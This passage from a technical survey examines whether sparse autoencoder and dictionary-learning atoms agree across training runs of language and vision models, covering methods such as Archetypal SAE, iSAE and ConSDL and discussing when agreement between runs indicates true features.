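The results on language models were mixed. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 atoms and nine seeds, the order of the atoms agreed well between runs, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. But averaged over the whole dictionary, the atoms agreed less than those of Matryoshka autoencoders, and only the early atoms agreed more. Late atoms appear in few of the lists used in training, so they are trained less. Ordering also makes training take more compute, and reconstruction was slightly worse.

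### Anchoring atoms to the data

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel et al., 2025) requires each atom to be a weighted average of activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. To keep this manageable, the method averages the k-means cluster centres of the activations rather than the activations themselves.

If the centres are f, g and f + g, with f and g perpendicular, the possible atoms fill the triangle between these three points. No atom can point along f − g, because no average contains a negative amount of g. An atom along f + g is still possible, so anchoring doesn't prevent merged atoms like the one for "lion".

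Fel and colleagues found that anchoring made atoms more similar across runs. In one example from a vision model, the anchored atoms separated a rabbit's ears, body, face and paws more finely than an ordinary TopK autoencoder did. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) left the method out of a larger comparison in *Beyond SAEs* because they couldn't get stable results with it in their settings. Anchoring adds a clustering step before training, which can distort a test of agreement because runs that use the same cluster centres start out partly alike.

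### Allowing negative coefficients and keeping atoms apart

A TopK autoencoder usually keeps only positive coefficients, so it needs two atoms, v and −v, if activations vary in both directions along a line. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, treats this as one of three obstacles to agreement. Its identifiable sparse autoencoder, iSAE, keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so one atom can represent both directions.

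The second obstacle is that a dictionary can leave the coefficients undetermined. Nelson and colleagues prove that there are dictionaries for which every encoder that uses certain atoms has a rival. The rival reconstructs the activations within the same error and uses no more than k atoms, but on some inputs it activates different ones. Four atoms in a plane illustrate the construction for k = 2:

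v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (0.89, 0.45), v₄ = (0.45, 0.89).

The activation (1, 1) equals both v₁ + v₂ and, up to rounding, 0.75v₃ + 0.75v₄. One run could always use the first pair and another the second. Their atoms would agree perfectly, but their nonzero coefficients would fall on different atoms. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training tends to produce them.

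Restricted isometry, which makes small groups of atoms behave almost as if they were perpendicular, would rule out this ambiguity but is intractable to check exactly. Nelson and colleagues therefore use an approximate version, which requires the condition, with δ below 1, only for the combined active atoms of any two activations that occur. The four atoms above fail because v₁ + v₂ − 0.75v₃ − 0.75v₄ equals zero although its coefficients are not zero.

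During training, iSAE adds a penalty for violating this property. For unit-length atoms, the penalty sums each atom's squared cosines with the others in its group, then averages these sums over the group. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the penalty would be about 79/768, or 0.10. On Pythia-160M, with 40 active atoms, training with the penalty lowered its value from 0.183 to 0.114. The penalty measures an average, whereas the property limits the worst combination.

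A second theorem applies to two runs that both satisfy the property and reconstruct every activation well enough. If the data also contain sufficiently varied combinations of atoms, the two runs have nearly the same atoms and coefficients, apart from order and sign. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a proof checker, they found their original assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it.

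The theorem sets a strict limit on error. With 40 active atoms, the error must stay below about 1/(24√40), or 0.7 per cent, of the longest activation's length, even in the best case. The trained autoencoders had typical errors of roughly 40 per cent, so the theorem doesn't guarantee agreement for these models, though it does explain what can cause disagreement.

The table shows agreement between runs with 4,096 atoms. "Overlap" is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching. With 40 active atoms per run, an overlap of 0.40 means about 23 are the same, and 0.63 means about 31 are.

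| Version | Artificial data, cosine | Artificial data, overlap | Pythia-160M, cosine | Pythia-160M, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE, which adds the penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE with a five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The artificial test favours negative coefficients because its features could take either sign, so a TopK dictionary needed twice as many atoms as it had. On Pythia, allowing negative coefficients still helped most, but the penalty lowered agreement. On the image model DINOv2, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585.

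The five-step encoder addresses the third obstacle, that a one-pass encoder can't compute the best coefficients. It worked almost perfectly on artificial data. On Pythia it gave the best reconstruction, but its runs agreed least with each other, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training. The penalty adds almost no training time, while the five-step encoder lengthened training from about four hours to five.

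### Solving for the coefficients during training

Choi and colleagues remove the encoder altogether. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), repeats these steps for each batch of activations:

1. Run 30 rounds of FISTA on each activation, with an L1 penalty and no negative coefficients.
2. Keep the atoms that FISTA selected, drop the penalty and refit their coefficients, which corrects the shrinkage.
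3. For each active atom, find the most similar atom that is active on the same input, and add a penalty if their cosine exceeds a set margin.
4. Hold the coefficients fixed, take one gradient step on the dictionary, and rescale every atom to length 1.

Step 2 revives dead atoms, and step 3 removes near-duplicates. On Pythia-160M, with 12,288 atoms, FISTA alone left 9,767 atoms dead, and the average cosine between runs was 0.29. Refitting revived all the dead atoms and raised the cosine to 0.84, but 3,191 atoms were near-duplicates. Step 3 removed the duplicates and lowered the cosine to 0.81. The duplicates had inflated the 0.84 figure, which fell to 0.79 when Choi and colleagues removed them before comparing runs.

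An experiment on artificial data supports solving for the coefficients during training, and not only afterwards. The researchers trained ordinary autoencoders, froze their dictionaries and recomputed the coefficients with FISTA. The table shows how well the coefficients correlated with the true ones when all features were equally common.

| Autoencoder | Atoms | Cosine with true atoms | Correlation, encoder | Correlation, FISTA |
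|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

With a good dictionary, FISTA recovered much of what the encoder had missed, but with a poor one it made almost no difference, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues had also found. Better coefficients therefore have to come early enough to improve the atoms.

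ConSDL passed this test in all 16 artificial settings, which combined four dictionary sizes (from 3,072 to 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions) with four degrees of inequality between common and rare features. About 60 features were active at a time. In every setting, ConSDL's atoms had an average cosine of at least 0.92 with the true atoms, and its coefficients had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the true coefficients. In the largest dictionary with equally common features, the best of six other methods reached a cosine of only 0.37.

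The artificial test was easier than a real one because every dictionary had exactly as many atoms as there were features, a number nobody knows for a language model, and because the features were active independently of one another. Even so, when feature frequencies were most unequal, ConSDL used about twice as many atoms per input as there were active features.

Choi and colleagues also compared the methods on real activations from GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M, DINOv2 and CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. They varied the data order as well as the initial weights. Averaged over 36 configurations, the cosine between ConSDL's matched atoms was 0.84, which is 17.6 per cent higher than the average of the six other methods. The correlation between coefficients was 0.78, which is 35.9 per cent higher than the other methods' average.

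These gains depend on a weak comparison group, and shrink to 1.9 and 13.3 per cent against the strongest alternative on each measure. MP-SAE, an autoencoder that picks its atoms one at a time, came closest to ConSDL on atom agreement, but its coefficients agreed much less. On Pythia, ConSDL's atoms agreed slightly less than MP-SAE's. Choi and colleagues also chose ConSDL's sparsity penalty partly by how well runs agreed, which favours ConSDL over methods with a fixed number of active atoms.

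The comparison contradicts the more favourable results for iSAE. The correlation of iSAE's coefficients across runs was only 0.43, against 0.69 for TopK. One possible reason is that one run may learn v and another −v. Their coefficients then have opposite signs, which lowers the average correlation unless researchers align the signs first.

With 12,288 atoms on Pythia-160M, ConSDL takes about 10 times as long to train per token as TopK and 22 times as long to use, not counting the time to run the language model. Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models. When they used the atoms to classify texts and images, ConSDL did about as well as the better autoencoders, so the extra agreement between runs brought no clear practical gain on those tasks.

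### From agreement to truth

A researcher who finds the same atom in every run may conclude that the network uses that direction. The argument has three premises:

1. Independent runs rarely find the same atom by chance.
2. If they do find the same atom, something they have in common produced it.
3. What they have in common is the network's own representation.

The first premise is well supported for independent runs, because a cosine of 0.7 between unrelated directions is practically impossible in hundreds of dimensions. But runs can also agree because they share a starting point, and training with new seeds exposes this. Two runs that start from the same frozen random dictionary agree perfectly, although their atoms contain no information about the network. A milder version happens in ordinary training. When Wang and colleagues trained ordered autoencoders on different text collections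 from the same initial weights, the runs' atoms were in almost the same order and had an average cosine of 0.8. The researchers suspect that the late atoms had hardly moved from their starting directions.

The second premise follows from the first. The third premise is the weak one, because runs also share the data, the score, the settings and the encoder's limitations.

The best evidence for trusting agreement between runs comes from Choi and colleagues' artificial data, where the true atoms and coefficients are known. Across all methods and settings, agreement correlated with recovery of the true values, at 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for coefficients. A dictionary that agrees well across seeds is therefore usually a good one, at least on data like these.

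Some correlation between agreement and accuracy was inevitable, because runs that all find the truth must agree. But runs can also agree without finding it. With 12,288 features that occurred at unequal rates, MP-SAE's atoms had an average cosine of 0.60 across runs but only 0.19 with the true atoms, little more than chance, and its reconstructions explained none of the variance. Comparing coefficients would have exposed the failure, since their correlation across runs was 0.05. But coefficients can share errors too. In the easiest setting, the ReLU autoencoder's coefficients had a correlation of 0.97 across runs but only 0.83 with the true coefficients.

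Every activation in the artificial data is also a sparse sum of fixed directions, as dictionary learning assumes. The best dictionary is then the true one, so these data can't show how often runs agree on a wrong answer when those assumptions fail, as they do for features that lie on a circle.

Disagreement between two runs sets a minimum error for at least one atom in each matched pair. If the matched atoms have a cosine of 0.84, for example, they are 33 degrees apart, so at least one of them must be 16 degrees or more from any given true direction. Agreement doesn't set a maximum error, because both atoms could be wrong in the same way.

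### Errors that every run shares

Runs of principal component analysis can agree exactly without finding any feature. Suppose two features lie 60 degrees apart, only one is active at a time, and each takes the values +1 and −1 equally often. The first principal component lies midway between them, 30 degrees from each, and the second is perpendicular to the first. Every sufficiently large sample gives these same two directions, even though neither is a feature.

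Sparse autoencoders can inherit this problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* studied models in which very large activations dominate the first principal component. The few atoms that lie almost exactly along this component recur in every run because it has so much variance, so their recurrence needn't mean that it is a concept. Atoms moderately aligned with it almost never recur, because each run divides that direction up differently. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important atoms failed to recur for this reason. When the component was removed before training, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top 50 recurred, depending on the model.

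The settings can also determine which atoms recur. In a single network, Pythia-70m, Lim and colleagues found that about 64 per cent of atoms were stable with 64 active at a time, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. Allowing too few active atoms can also make every run return the same mixed atoms.

Agreement between runs at one dictionary size also doesn't show that the size is right, because runs at another size can agree on a different level of detail. In CLIP, ConSDL found one reproducible atom for golden retrievers in a small dictionary, and six related atoms, for features such as fur, tails and puppies, in a larger one. Across the four models, 45 to 55 per cent of the reproducible atoms in the small dictionaries had at least two counterparts in the large ones.

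With artificial data, researchers can check for shared errors directly. If two atoms each have a cosine of c with the true direction and miss it in unrelated ways, the cosine between them is about c². For the ordered autoencoders of Wang and colleagues, c averaged 0.81, which predicts 0.66, the agreement they measured. The ordinary autoencoders averaged 0.48 with the truth, which predicts about 0.23, but they averaged 0.57 with each other. Independent errors can't easily produce that, so these runs must have made some of the same mistakes.

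### Which tests rule out which explanations

Runs that train on the same activations can also agree on a chance pattern in them. In the earlier example of a rare concept, the average of 1,000 occurrences had a cosine of 0.40 with the concept's direction. Two runs that both recover this average agree perfectly, but if each run had a separate set of 1,000 occurrences, the directions they found would have a cosine of only 0.16 with each other. Wang and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind on Pythia-70M, where agreement was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower between runs on different text collections than between runs on the same one. Some of that drop may reflect real differences between the collections.

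Fresh text doesn't help if the pattern is present in all text. In that case, researchers need the untrained networks described earlier, whose dictionaries reflect the input and the architecture but nothing learned. A learned pattern may still have no effect on later layers, and only an intervention can show whether it does. Li recommends that studies of agreement report how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output, as well as how many have a high cosine similarity. In DINOv2, the share of pairs with the same effect was higher at layer 11 than at layer 6.

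| Other explanation for a recurring atom | Do runs with different seeds rule it out? | Test that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights or data order | Yes, if the runs share neither | More independent seeds |
| Duplicate atoms | No | Comparison after removing duplicates |
| Chance pattern in the sample | Only if each run has its own data | Held-out or separate texts |
| Very large variance along one direction | No | Retraining without that direction |
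| Dictionary size, sparsity or score | No | Other settings and methods; artificial data |
| Structure of the input, not learned | No | Random baseline: an untrained network |
| Pattern that the network doesn't use | No | Interventions, compared with random directions |

Failure to recur across runs is limited evidence against an atom, because dictionaries with too few atoms can differ even if every atom in them is correct. Nelson and colleagues call agreement a prerequisite for finding the network's true features. This holds for a complete dictionary, since two different dictionaries can't both be the full list of true features. But an atom found in only one run can still be correct, and interventions can test it without a second run.
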